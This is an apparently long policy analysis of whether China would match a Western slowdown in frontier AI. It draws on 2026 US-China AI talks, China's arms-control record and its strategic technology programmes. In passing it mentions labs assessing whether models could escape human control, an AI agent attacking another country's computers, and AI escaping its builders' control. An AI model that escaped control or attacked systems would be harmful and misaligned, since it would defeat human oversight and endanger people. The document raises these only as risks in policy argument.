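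Companies have gone slightly further than the ministries. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that DeepSeek hired an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Tencent published independent assessments of the most serious risks of its Hy4 model. These steps are recent, and according to an analysis Thorbecke cites, developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Moonshot limited a capability that the scientists had named, but it did so voluntarily and in only one model, so it could restore the capability in the next.

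### Trump and Xi in 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and then none for more than two years. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing*). Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful, crediting the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

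Talks between China and the US resumed in September. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held a first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. Two weeks earlier, in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), Thorbecke had argued that safety talks must stay separate from the economic contest so that neither side could use existential risks as bargaining chips. The two governments instead put AI on the same agenda as tariffs. That may make talks easier to arrange, but a tariff dispute could also end them.

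Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. In the Oval Office, he urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China listed both as the seventh of eight outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). A comparison in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House's wording was nearly identical.

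The channel could help if, for instance, an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other and officials had to work out quickly whether it was acting on orders. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Neither the channel nor the dialogue requires anyone to limit AI development.

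The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the two governments' accounts differed much more. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

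China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI. Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, although the same article reports that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

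| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Next AI dialogue (September) | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| What to call the technology (September) | Both sides will call it "super intelligence" | Calls it "AI" |
| Joint guardrails (November) | Trump says some are required | Not mentioned |
| People involved in military decisions (November) | Bessent says both leaders agreed | Not mentioned |
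| AI under human control (November) | Not among the agreements Trump and Bessent described | Xi says both countries should ensure it |

Xinhua's article also doesn't mention a session of the AI dialogue, which China had promised for that month.

Bessent may be right even though China hasn't confirmed his claim. After the May summit, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, but Chinese statements did not affirm this, as Arms Control Today reported in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. China's September list, however, includes an agreement that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. Beijing may therefore have accepted something in Shenzhen that it wasn't ready to publish. Until China publishes the military understanding, it remains weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments put in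 writing. A Chinese text repeating Bessent's claim would help confirm it, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The understanding would restrict how armies use AI, not what labs build, even if China confirmed it. As Bessent described it, no major military operation should begin without a person involved. An officer could comply with that and still launch a thousand drones that choose their own targets. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

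### Terms for a deal, or reasons to avoid one?

China's three recurring conditions are a central role for the UN, a voice for developing countries and an end to what it calls technology blockades. Each is a bargaining term if the other side could meet it and Beijing would then do something in return, but an excuse if nobody could meet it or if Beijing would then raise another objection.

China's request for a UN process is its most flexible condition in practice. China has made small agreements with the United States alone: the nuclear statement, the AI dialogue and the incident channel. It will probably keep asking for a UN process, since it has many friends at the UN and the process is slow. If it refused to accept a limit on frontier models until all 193 member states approved it, that would be a good reason to suspect an excuse, because only a few countries have labs that could build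 such models.

Washington would give up fairly little by granting developing countries a voice. Doing so could also fit with a slowdown, because a cap on the most powerful models need not stop a hospital in Kenya from using existing ones. But negotiators might spend their time on access and training and put off discussing limits, as China's own action plan mostly does.

The demand to end technology blockades is harder to judge. Before the September talks, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country, Thorbecke reports. American policy gives that fear some basis. The rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting did not resolve the disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump,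 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

China is buying few of the chips it is allowed to buy. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 while China builds its own supply. More licences for older chips would therefore be a weak incentive for China to hold back. Beijing may want the newest chips, chipmaking machines, or an end to being treated as a threat, but it hasn't said in its public texts which of these would be enough.

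China's proposals also don't specify what it would give in return. None offers to cap training runs, delay a model or admit inspectors if Washington lifts its controls. That makes the conditions look more like general complaints than terms. But governments rarely disclose their terms before a negotiation, and the United States hasn't opened one on limits. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) think neither country is ready to slow down, though they see plenty for the two to discuss.

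While Washington refuses limits, Xi can call for human control of AI without having to accept any disadvantage for Chinese labs. If the US offered to limit a particular kind of training on condition that China did the same and let outsiders check, Beijing would have to accept, bargain or refuse. A request for specific changes to the export controls in exchange for a specific limit would show that China's conditions for accepting limits were real negotiating terms. They would look much more like excuses if Beijing replied only that the matter belonged at the UN.

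## China's record of answering other countries' restraint in arms control

Arms control shows more directly than AI diplomacy how China responds to restraint, because other countries have several times limited their weapons while China was free to continue with its own.

| Who held back, and from what | What China did | Which response it fits |
|---|---|---|
| America, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground in 1963 | Tested above ground until 1980 | Carried on |
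| The Soviet Union, Britain, America and France paused all nuclear tests in the early 1990s | Tested faster from 1994, then stopped in July 1996 | Sped up, then reciprocated |
| America and Russia capped their long-range warheads until February 2026 | Kept a small force, then more than doubled it after 2019 | Carried on, then sped up for other reasons |
| America and the Soviet Union (later Russia) agreed to give up ground-launched medium-range missiles, from 1987 to 2019 | Built a large force of them | Carried on |
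| The other four recognised nuclear powers declared an end to making bomb material by 1996 | Had already stopped, without declaring it | None, because it stopped for its own reasons |
| America promised in 2022 not to destroy satellites in missile tests | Voted against a UN resolution asking others to promise the same | Carried on |
| America gave up biological weapons in 1969 | Joined the ban in 1984 | Possibly reciprocated, 15 years later |
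| Most countries agreed to ban chemical weapons in 1993 | Joined from the start and accepted inspections | Accepted a mutual limit |

### Nuclear testing

A nuclear test resembles a frontier training run because both show whether a new design works. A country that stops testing keeps its weapons but finds it much harder to improve them, like a lab that stops training.

In July 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. China, which had not yet exploded a bomb, proposed instead that every country promise not to use, make, test or trade nuclear weapons and destroy those it had (Peking Review, 1963). The three powers were unlikely to agree to that. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. In *The Atomic Bomb* (1964), a statement issued that day, the Chinese government called the partial ban "a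 big fraud" meant to preserve the three powers' monopoly. China last tested above ground in 1980, 17 years after the three powers had agreed to stop.

China had its next chance to match other countries' restraint at the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. France also paused its testing. In July 1993, President Clinton extended the American moratorium on condition that no other country tested. China tested that October, and Clinton kept the moratorium anyway.

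Talks on banning all nuclear tests began in Geneva in January 1994. China wanted no treaty before 1996 so that it could keep testing, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. In *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, Gill and Medeiros calculate that China carried out six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice its historical average. Some took place in July and August, months in which it had never tested before. Its negotiators also asked for an exception for "peaceful" explosions and objected to the proposed inspections. Gill and Medeiros think these demands probably bought time, because China dropped most of them soon after announcing that it would test only once more.

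China was therefore speeding up its tests, but probably to finish before the treaty rather than to exploit the other countries' moratorium. In 1992 and 1993, when the others had stopped testing but no treaty was close, China tested three times, about its usual rate.

China carried out its last acknowledged nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. That September it became the second country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, after the United States (*China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). Neither country has ratified the treaty, and it can't take effect until both do.

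The decision to stop nuclear testing divided the Chinese government. Gill and Medeiros report that weapons scientists and the military considered China "not technically ready". The foreign ministry argued that China's reputation and diplomacy depended on signing the test ban treaty. Japan had frozen its grants to China after the test of May 1995, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had protested about pollution from the test site at Lop Nur. After France finished its last tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. China's leaders sided with the foreign ministry, and the treaty became the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its weapons.

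Other countries' restraint did influence China, mainly by leaving it isolated. But China stopped testing almost four years after the last American test, and by then it may have had most of what it needed. Hui Zhang reports in *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026) that the warheads in today's growing arsenal use designs completed before the tests ended. When the government announced its moratorium, it said it already had a "capable and effective" nuclear force (Qin, *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 1996). China became isolated and finished its designs at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more in its decision to stop.

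### The alleged test of 2020

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests, which President Trump had announced in October 2025.

The seismic evidence for a Chinese nuclear test is weak, according to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). The international monitoring network recorded two tiny events twelve seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 tons it can reliably detect. The network's head said the data could not establish the cause, and the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. According to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of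 Chinese nuclear test* (2026), an American official said the signals looked like a single explosion. The official also said China had refused to allow monitoring stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada.

DiNanno also claimed that China muffled its explosions by setting them off in large underground cavities. In rock, this can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The treaty provides ways to investigate such small explosions, but only once it takes effect.

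The best example of Chinese reciprocation is therefore in doubt, and nobody outside China can settle the matter. Even if the accusation is true, China gave up a great deal in 1996, because explosions of less than 100 tons can help with safety and simple low-yield weapons but can't replace full tests of a new hydrogen bomb.

### Warheads

China's nuclear force stayed small for half a century. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, Fravel and Medeiros (2010) explain that it was meant to deter an attack by giving China the ability to strike back and cause unacceptable damage. A country that can do this gains little from having many more warheads. Zhang reports that China stopped building warheads in the 1980s once it could hit back at Soviet cities, although it could barely have retaliated against the United States.

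Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, estimated in the 1990s that China had the technical capacity to make its nuclear force two to three times as large (*Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*). China left most of that capacity unused for two decades, so its restraint was partly a choice. But it had made that choice before the superpowers made their deepest cuts, and those cuts did not cause it.

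China had about 290 warheads in 2019. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the number at about 620 in January 2026. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), published in July, gives about 600, with more in production. The two estimates share authors, so they don't confirm each other. China has also built about 320 silos for long-range missiles, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000 by the start of 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year. SIPRI estimates that it added about 20 in 2025.

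During most of this growth, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The two countries still have 83 percent of the world's usable warheads, roughly 4,400 in Russia and 3,700 in the United States. But the United States now has about six times as many warheads as China, down from about thirteen times as many in 2019.

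China has refused to join nuclear arms talks with Washington and Moscow, and its conditions for joining have shifted. In the early 1980s it said it would consider joining once the superpowers had halved their arsenals, Gill and Medeiros note, but by 1988 it wanted "drastic" or "substantial" reductions. Washington and Moscow have since cut their combined total by more than 80 percent from its 1986 peak. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said China would gladly take part if the United States came down to China's level. A weaker country can reasonably refuse to make its inferiority permanent, but China's condition has changed as the other side has come closer to meeting it, which makes it look more like an excuse than a real condition.

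### Why the arsenal grew

Zhang dates China's decision on the size of its new force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. The superpowers had signed their first treaty cutting long-range weapons in 1991 and New START in 2010. If China had been exploiting these American and Russian caps, its build-up would probably have begun soon after them.

Zhang attributes the build-up to a change of adversary. China had designed its nuclear force against the Soviet Union, but after 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main threat. They worried that American missiles could destroy most of China's weapons in a first strike and that missile defences could stop the rest. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) reaches a similar view from Chinese strategic writings. Chinese strategists increasingly fear that America's non-nuclear weapons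 could threaten China's nuclear forces, and that America might use a small nuclear weapon in a regional war. The dilemma is "entangled" because an improvement in one side's non-nuclear weapons can prompt a nuclear response from the other.

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that such technical worries are the main cause of China's nuclear build-up. In *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) notes that China did not greatly expand its arsenal when President Reagan announced a missile shield in 1983, or when the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Fixed silos are also an expensive way to get past a shield. Many Chinese nuclear experts had not expected the build-up and still don't understand its military purpose. When foreign researchers found the silos, state media said they were windmills, although blaming American weapons would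 have put pressure on Washington. Zhao concludes that Xi wants a larger arsenal mainly to make the United States accept China's political system and live peacefully with it. According to Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted*, Zhao has more recently written that Beijing thought its apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness.

Zhang's account answers one of these points, because in 1983 China saw the United States as almost an ally and had little reason to fear its missile shield. It doesn't explain the silence about the silos or the experts' surprise. Both accounts can be partly right, since a leader who feels threatened may want weapons for both military and political reasons.

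Zhang's and Zhao's accounts have different implications for a Western slowdown in AI. On Zhang's account, American restraint failed partly because New START capped warheads but left the United States free to improve the defences and precision weapons that China feared. Similarly, a slowdown might do little to reassure Beijing if export controls on chips stayed in place. On Zhao's account, Chinese leaders might take a slowdown as proof that China's growing strength had made America more cautious, and continue their own AI development.

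### Medium-range missiles and bomb material

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China was not a party and built a large force of such missiles. In 2017 the head of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty if China had signed it.

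These missiles suit China because Taiwan, Japan and the American bases in the region are all within their range. The treaty allowed the United States to put similar missiles on ships and aircraft. Still, China benefited from a limit that bound only others, and it refused to join. The United States withdrew in 2019, mainly accusing Russia of cheating but also citing China's missiles. Zhao notes that Beijing then worried about American interest in placing new missiles near China. China has continued to expand this force, and Kristensen and Korda think it added launchers for its DF-26 missile in 2025.

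China was more restrained in making plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials for nuclear bombs. Zhang says it stopped in the 1980s, when it judged its force sufficient. By 1996 the other four recognised nuclear powers had publicly declared that they would make no more for weapons. China never did, so it can start again without the embarrassment of breaking a promise. An unannounced Chinese pause in frontier AI training would be just as easy to end, and foreigners might not know about it.

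### Satellites

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States had last destroyed a satellite in 1985, and the Soviet Union had stopped its own tests in 1982. In its 1996 statement on nuclear testing, China had asked that no country develop space weapons that undermined strategic security.

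The United States shot down a failing satellite in 2008, then promised in April 2022 to conduct no more destructive tests of this kind. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to ask all countries to make the same promise. China and Russia voted against. China objected that the resolution covered only one kind of test and left countries free to develop and use space weapons. China prefers a treaty it first proposed with Russia in 2008, which would ban weapons in orbit but not the development of missiles that can hit satellites from the ground.

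In 1963, China had also responded to a partial limit by demanding a broader one. Such a demand can be sincere, but it leaves China free to continue while others consider it. China has been more restrained in practice than in its vote, as it hasn't destroyed another satellite since 2007.

### Biological and chemical weapons

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. The convention banning them took effect in 1975, and China joined in 1984. The convention has no inspections, and the State Department says it can't confirm that China got rid of an earlier biological weapons programme, which China denies ever having had. China may have been reciprocating, but it joined fifteen years after Nixon's decision, and outsiders can't check its compliance.

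The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better example of cooperation. China signed it in 1993 and ratified it in 1997, declared former production sites and let inspectors in. Gill and Medeiros count it as the second time China accepted a verifiable limit on its own weapons. But China joined alongside most other countries, so it was not responding to another country's unilateral restraint. China also gained from the treaty, which obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army left in China during the Second World War.

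### Learning, adaptation and pressure

The scholarly debate uses terms from Johnston's 1996 article, "Learning versus Adaptation". A government learns if it changes its beliefs about what makes it secure, for example by coming to believe that its own weapons can make it less safe. It adapts if it keeps its beliefs but changes its tactics because the incentives have changed. Johnston found that adaptation explained most of China's arms control policy in the 1980s and early 1990s. Gill and Medeiros found much the same in the test ban decision, which Chinese officials justified by national interest rather than shared security.

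Johnston later argued in *Social States*, a book on China in international institutions between 1980 and 2000, that material interests don't fully explain why a country might cooperate when doing so reduces its power. A country may also care about its standing with other governments, even when they can do little to punish it. The test ban fits this explanation well, because China's leaders overruled their weapons scientists to avoid isolation.

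*Reluctant Restraint*, Evan Medeiros's 2007 book on China's exports of nuclear and missile technology, concludes that persistent American pressure and incentives did much to reduce those exports. In one case that Gill and Medeiros describe, China promised in 1997 to begin no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and dropped the sale of two power reactors and a plant that could have helped Iran enrich uranium. In return, the United States put a dormant agreement on civil nuclear trade into effect. Chinese officials said their main motive was better relations with Washington.

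China also looked for gaps in such promises. After pledging in 1988 to stop selling Silkworm missiles to Iran, it helped Iran make its own version. It also described the reactor sale as "suspended", while Washington said it had ended. An AI agreement could fail similarly if, for instance, it limited large training runs but not the use of existing models to design better ones.

These explanations imply different Chinese responses to a slowdown. If China mainly adapts to its incentives, a unilateral slowdown will change little unless it alters them. If China cares about its standing, it is more likely to hold back when every other major power already has. China was in that position in 1996, but it is not in AI, because the American government refuses to slow down. Learning would matter most if Chinese leaders came to see frontier AI as dangerous to themselves, because they would then have a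 reason to hold back that did not depend on American goodwill.

### Does China wait until it has caught up?

On one reading of this record, China accepts limits once they no longer freeze it in an inferior position. This fits its opposition to a test ban in 1963, which would have prevented it from getting a reliable bomb, and its refusal to accept warhead limits while the superpowers have several times as many warheads.

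The 1996 test ban fits the pattern less well. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, and American laboratories had far better ways to study warheads without exploding them. China signed the treaty even though it made that inferiority permanent. It evidently wanted an adequate force rather than one equal to America's. The INF Treaty is a different kind of exception, because joining it would have required China to give up an advantage.

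A better summary is that China accepts a limit when it already has enough for its purposes and would lose little by stopping, especially if refusing would isolate it. Even this doesn't explain its 2022 vote on satellite tests, when it had already shown that it could destroy a satellite and only eight other countries voted with it. It may have wanted to keep the option of testing against a rival that relies heavily on satellites. The summary also has several conditions and is based on only eight cases, so it could fit them without predicting what China would do next.

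Because China trails in AI, Beijing would probably see a cap that kept both sides at their current levels much as it saw the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty. If it acted as it has before, it would reject the cap, propose something broader and keep developing AI. If it expected to sign eventually, it might speed up first, as it did with nuclear tests from 1994. A treaty with a start date a year away would encourage this, although the chip shortage would limit how much Chinese labs could speed up.

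China's slowness to reciprocate is a more serious problem for a unilateral slowdown. It stopped nuclear testing almost four years after the United States did. Clinton could safely keep his moratorium after China violated the moratorium's condition by testing, because a few Chinese tests could not overturn America's nuclear advantage. A president who waited that long for China to slow its AI development might lose America's lead, unless the compute shortage slowed China as much as Parrack expects.

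It is also unclear how much AI would be enough. A few hundred warheads that can survive an attack will deter almost any enemy, and the next hundred add little. But a better AI model can always bring in more customers or find more flaws in an enemy's software. If China wants AI mainly for economic growth, it may never reach a point where it would lose little by stopping.

### Where the comparison breaks down

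Nuclear weapons have no civilian market, so when China stopped testing them, the main losers were its weapons laboratories and the military. A limit on frontier AI would cost Alibaba, Moonshot and their investors money, and could slow the adoption that Beijing wants. China's leaders would therefore have more reason to refuse a limit on AI than they had to refuse a halt to nuclear testing. They would also have to control private companies, whereas the state ran the nuclear programme itself.

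AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Outsiders found the missile silos in satellite images and can detect a large nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. They can also see a big data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. The dispute over 2020 shows that countries may still disagree about whether a treaty has been broken when the forbidden activity is small enough to hide. Secret AI development would be even harder to detect, so each side would have more reason to suspect the other of cheating.

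The comparison with arms control may be too pessimistic, because an AI that escaped human control could threaten the country that built it before any other, whereas a stored warhead mainly threatens the enemy. Chinese leaders who believed this would see some benefit in stopping even if the United States did not. Biological weapons come closest to posing the same danger, since a disease can spread back to the country that released it. The Soviet Union still expanded its biological weapons programme in secret after signing the ban in 1972.

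## Whether China's strategic programmes follow America's pace or their own plans

China's large technology programmes show how much the United States influences what Chinese leaders decide to build and how fast. If that influence is strong, an American AI slowdown might slow China too, but if the leaders mostly follow their own plans, Chinese labs would probably carry on.

A country might start a programme, set its speed or size, or end it in response to a rival's move. It can follow the rival in some of these ways and not in others.

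| Programme | Did a foreign move start it? | Did one set its speed? | Did one set its size? | Did one end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite, 1958–1970 | Yes, Sputnik | No, political turmoil delayed it | Partly, since Mao wanted to outdo America's small satellites | No, it reached its goal |
| Missile defence, from about 1964 to about 1980 | Unclear | No sign of it | No sign of it | No, the technology was too hard |
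| Neutron bomb, 1977–1988 | Partly | Partly, through fear of a test ban | China apparently never deployed any | Possibly |
| 863 research programme, 1986–2016 | Yes, America's "Star Wars" plan | No | No | No |
| Crewed spaceflight, since 1992 | Indirectly, through 863 | No | No | Still running |
| BeiDou satellite navigation, since the 1990s | Partly | Possibly, after 1996 | Yes, it had to replace America's GPS | Still running |
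| National AI plan, since 2017 | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Still running |
| Chatbots, since 2022 | Partly | Yes, ChatGPT | No, chips limit it | Still running |

China has often started strategic programmes in response to foreign moves, but those moves have less often set the programmes' pace. No programme in the table clearly ended because a rival stopped.

### From Star Wars to a research programme

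In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles that critics called "Star Wars". His speech did not mention China, but it started an argument among Chinese officials that lasted almost three years. *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009) reconstructs the argument from Chinese histories. One camp wanted a high-technology programme in reply, while the other wanted to keep to modest projects until the economy was stronger.

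Neither camp was mainly worried about American missiles, since China was then on good terms with the United States. Li Bin (2013) writes in *What China's Missile Intercept Test Means* that Chinese scientists saw Star Wars as a way to promote American science and feared that the technical gap would widen. European governments added to the pressure in 1985 by launching Eureka, a joint research programme.

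On 3 March 1986 four veterans of China's nuclear weapons programme bypassed the bureaucracy by having a relative of Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, hand him a letter proposing a national research effort. Deng endorsed it two days later. When officials asked one of the four for a budget, he suggested 10 million yuan. The government approved 10 billion, equal to about half of that year's defence budget, though the programme ran for decades. It was named 863 after the year and month of the letter. RSIS (2013), a Singapore research school, ranks it as China's most important civilian and military research effort since the bomb and satellite programmes.

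Reagan's Star Wars speech prompted China to invest, but Chinese officials chose what to invest in. Deng wanted technology with both civilian and military uses, and gave priority to the civilian uses. The resulting 863 programme covered seven fields, including biology, energy and automation, most of which had little to do with shooting down missiles. The US dropped Star Wars in 1993, but China continued the 863 programme until 2016 and then merged it into a successor.

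### Competing stories about BeiDou

BeiDou is China's alternative to the American Global Positioning System (GPS), and Chinese accounts trace its development to several foreign triggers. State media used to cite the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship that reportedly lost its GPS signal during a standoff with the United States in 1993. A retired senior military official instead named an "unforgettable humiliation" during the 1996 crisis over Taiwan, as Chan reported in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*.

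The idea is older than either event. In 1983, Chen Fangyun, one of the four scientists who wrote to Deng, was explaining how two satellites could determine a position, according to Beijing Review (2009). EurAsian Times' *"Breathing Fire" After Yinhe Embarrassment* notes that Western scholars also date China's interest to the 1980s, and that some think the use of GPS in the 1991 Gulf War strengthened it.

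The crises probably mattered because they helped BeiDou's supporters win an argument inside China. *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) reports that BeiDou met early resistance at home and that support for it was not always firm. The fear of losing GPS in a war gave the military a strong reply to such doubts. An estimate for the US Congress, cited by the Taipei Times (2018), put China's expected spending on the system by 2020 at between $9 billion and $10.6 billion.

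If America had stopped improving GPS, China would still have had reason to build its own navigation system, because Washington could still have switched the signal off. Likewise, an American AI slowdown would not remove China's reason for building its own chips and models to escape dependence on American ones.

### AlphaGo and ChatGPT

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game played in China for thousands of years. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie, and two months later Beijing published its national AI plan. Two professors who had advised the government told *The New York Times* that the matches had spurred politicians to invest, according to the think tank CNAS (2017).

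Commentators disagree about which AlphaGo match was China's "Sputnik moment". The investor Kai-Fu Lee chooses Ke Jie's defeat, while the Council on Foreign Relations chooses Lee Sedol's. Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have started the plan, because *The New York Times* reported that same month that China had already spent billions on AI research and was preparing a new multibillion-dollar initiative (quoted in Slashdot, *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*). American policy probably influenced the plan too. The Obama administration had published a 58-page paper on AI nine months before China's plan (Axios, 2017). AlphaGo and the paper probably made an existing effort larger and more urgent.

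ChatGPT had a faster effect, mainly on companies. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and Baidu presented its own chatbot, Ernie, three and a half months later. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek were founded in 2023. Chinese work on large language models had begun earlier, though. Zhipu, for example, published one with 130 billion parameters in August 2022. ChatGPT showed Chinese companies and investors that such models could attract a mass market, and they hurried to build them. ChatGPT is the clearest case in the table of a foreign product setting the speed of a Chinese programme.

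### A space programme with its own deadlines

China's first attempt to put people into space ended in August 1978, when Deng cancelled a project that had made little progress for lack of money. He said China "should not participate in the space race" and should concentrate on practical satellites. No American flew in space between 1975 and 1981, but Deng evidently didn't see this gap as an opportunity.

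Reagan's "Star Wars" missile-defence plan revived Chinese interest in human spaceflight. At a symposium on the plan and China's future in space, the rocket scientist Ren Xinmin argued that a space station would be a symbol of global power, and that the gap with other countries would grow if China waited, China Daily reports. The 863 programme then paid for a committee to study human spaceflight. The committee argued for years over whether to build a space shuttle or a capsule. At one point it favoured the shuttle by 84 points to 83.69, but it eventually chose the capsule. Opponents said it would be pointless to repeat what the superpowers had done decades earlier. Premier Li Peng reportedly said he couldn't call the programme a wise decision, but that it was one China had to make.

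The Politburo Standing Committee approved the programme on 21 September 1992. The Soviet Union had collapsed nine months earlier, so the original space race was over. China's leaders wanted a first test launch by 1998, or 1999 at the latest. By 1997 the capsule was eighteen months behind schedule. To meet the deadline, engineers converted a capsule meant for ground tests and shortened the testing of its engines. They still delayed the launch by a month to repair faults, and it succeeded in November 1999.

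The engineers cut tests because they had promised their own leaders a date. No rival was close enough to force them to hurry. An American slowdown might therefore do little to make a Chinese AI lab more careful if the lab had promised Beijing or its investors a date.

In February 2003 the American space shuttle *Columbia* broke up, killing its crew, and NASA stopped flying shuttles for more than two years. China still launched its first crewed flight that October, as planned, but the flight carried one astronaut for one day instead of two astronauts for three days. Kulacki and Lewis mention other possible reasons for the change, including a Russian capsule that landed 400 kilometres off target and the SARS epidemic in Beijing, so it is hard to tell how much of the caution came from the American accident.

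America's retreat from the Moon is a closer parallel to an AI slowdown. According to The Space Review, the head of NASA, Mike Griffin, said in January 2008 that he would be surprised if Americans returned to the Moon before the Chinese got there. Two years later President Obama moved to cancel Constellation, the programme meant to take them back. China's leaders then approved the space station they had been planning since 1992, rather than a race to the Moon. They didn't announce a goal of landing people there by 2030 until 2023, when the United States had been working on its own return for several years. The cancellation didn't stop China's space programme or visibly speed it up, and America's renewed effort may have influenced the 2030 date more than the cancellation did.

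Kulacki and Lewis explain China's behaviour with a phrase its space scientists use, "a place for one's mat", which roughly means a seat at the table. On this view, China wants to join the leading countries rather than beat them, and fear of falling behind drives it more than hope of coming first. This fits the space cases well. But political authorities vet the Chinese histories that Kulacki and Lewis rely on, and saying that China only wanted a seat makes it look good to foreigners. The study also ends in 2003, when China was decades behind and couldn't realistically have aimed for first place.

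### The neutron bomb

A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb that kills mainly by radiation and causes less blast damage than an ordinary nuclear weapon. In June 1977 *The Washington Post* revealed American plans to build one for use against Soviet tanks in Europe. That September Zhang Aiping, the general in charge of China's strategic weapons research, published a poem in *People's Daily* saying neutron bombs were "not difficult". Chinese scientists began work on one.

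Of these cases, President Carter's decision in April 1978 to postpone production of the neutron bomb is the most like a unilateral American slowdown. Ray (2015), in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, a study for the American military's National Defense University, shows that China carried on developing its own. China's foreign minister complained to Washington that Carter had got nothing from Moscow in return.

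China had reasons to develop a neutron bomb that Carter's decision didn't affect. It feared an invasion by the Soviet Union, which had 54 divisions near the border by the early 1980s. Deng had also told weapons scientists in 1966 that China must do what others had done. Carter's restraint was also short. President Reagan resumed production in 1981, a year before China's first test related to the bomb. Three years of American restraint therefore didn't stop Chinese research, but the case doesn't show what a longer period would have done.

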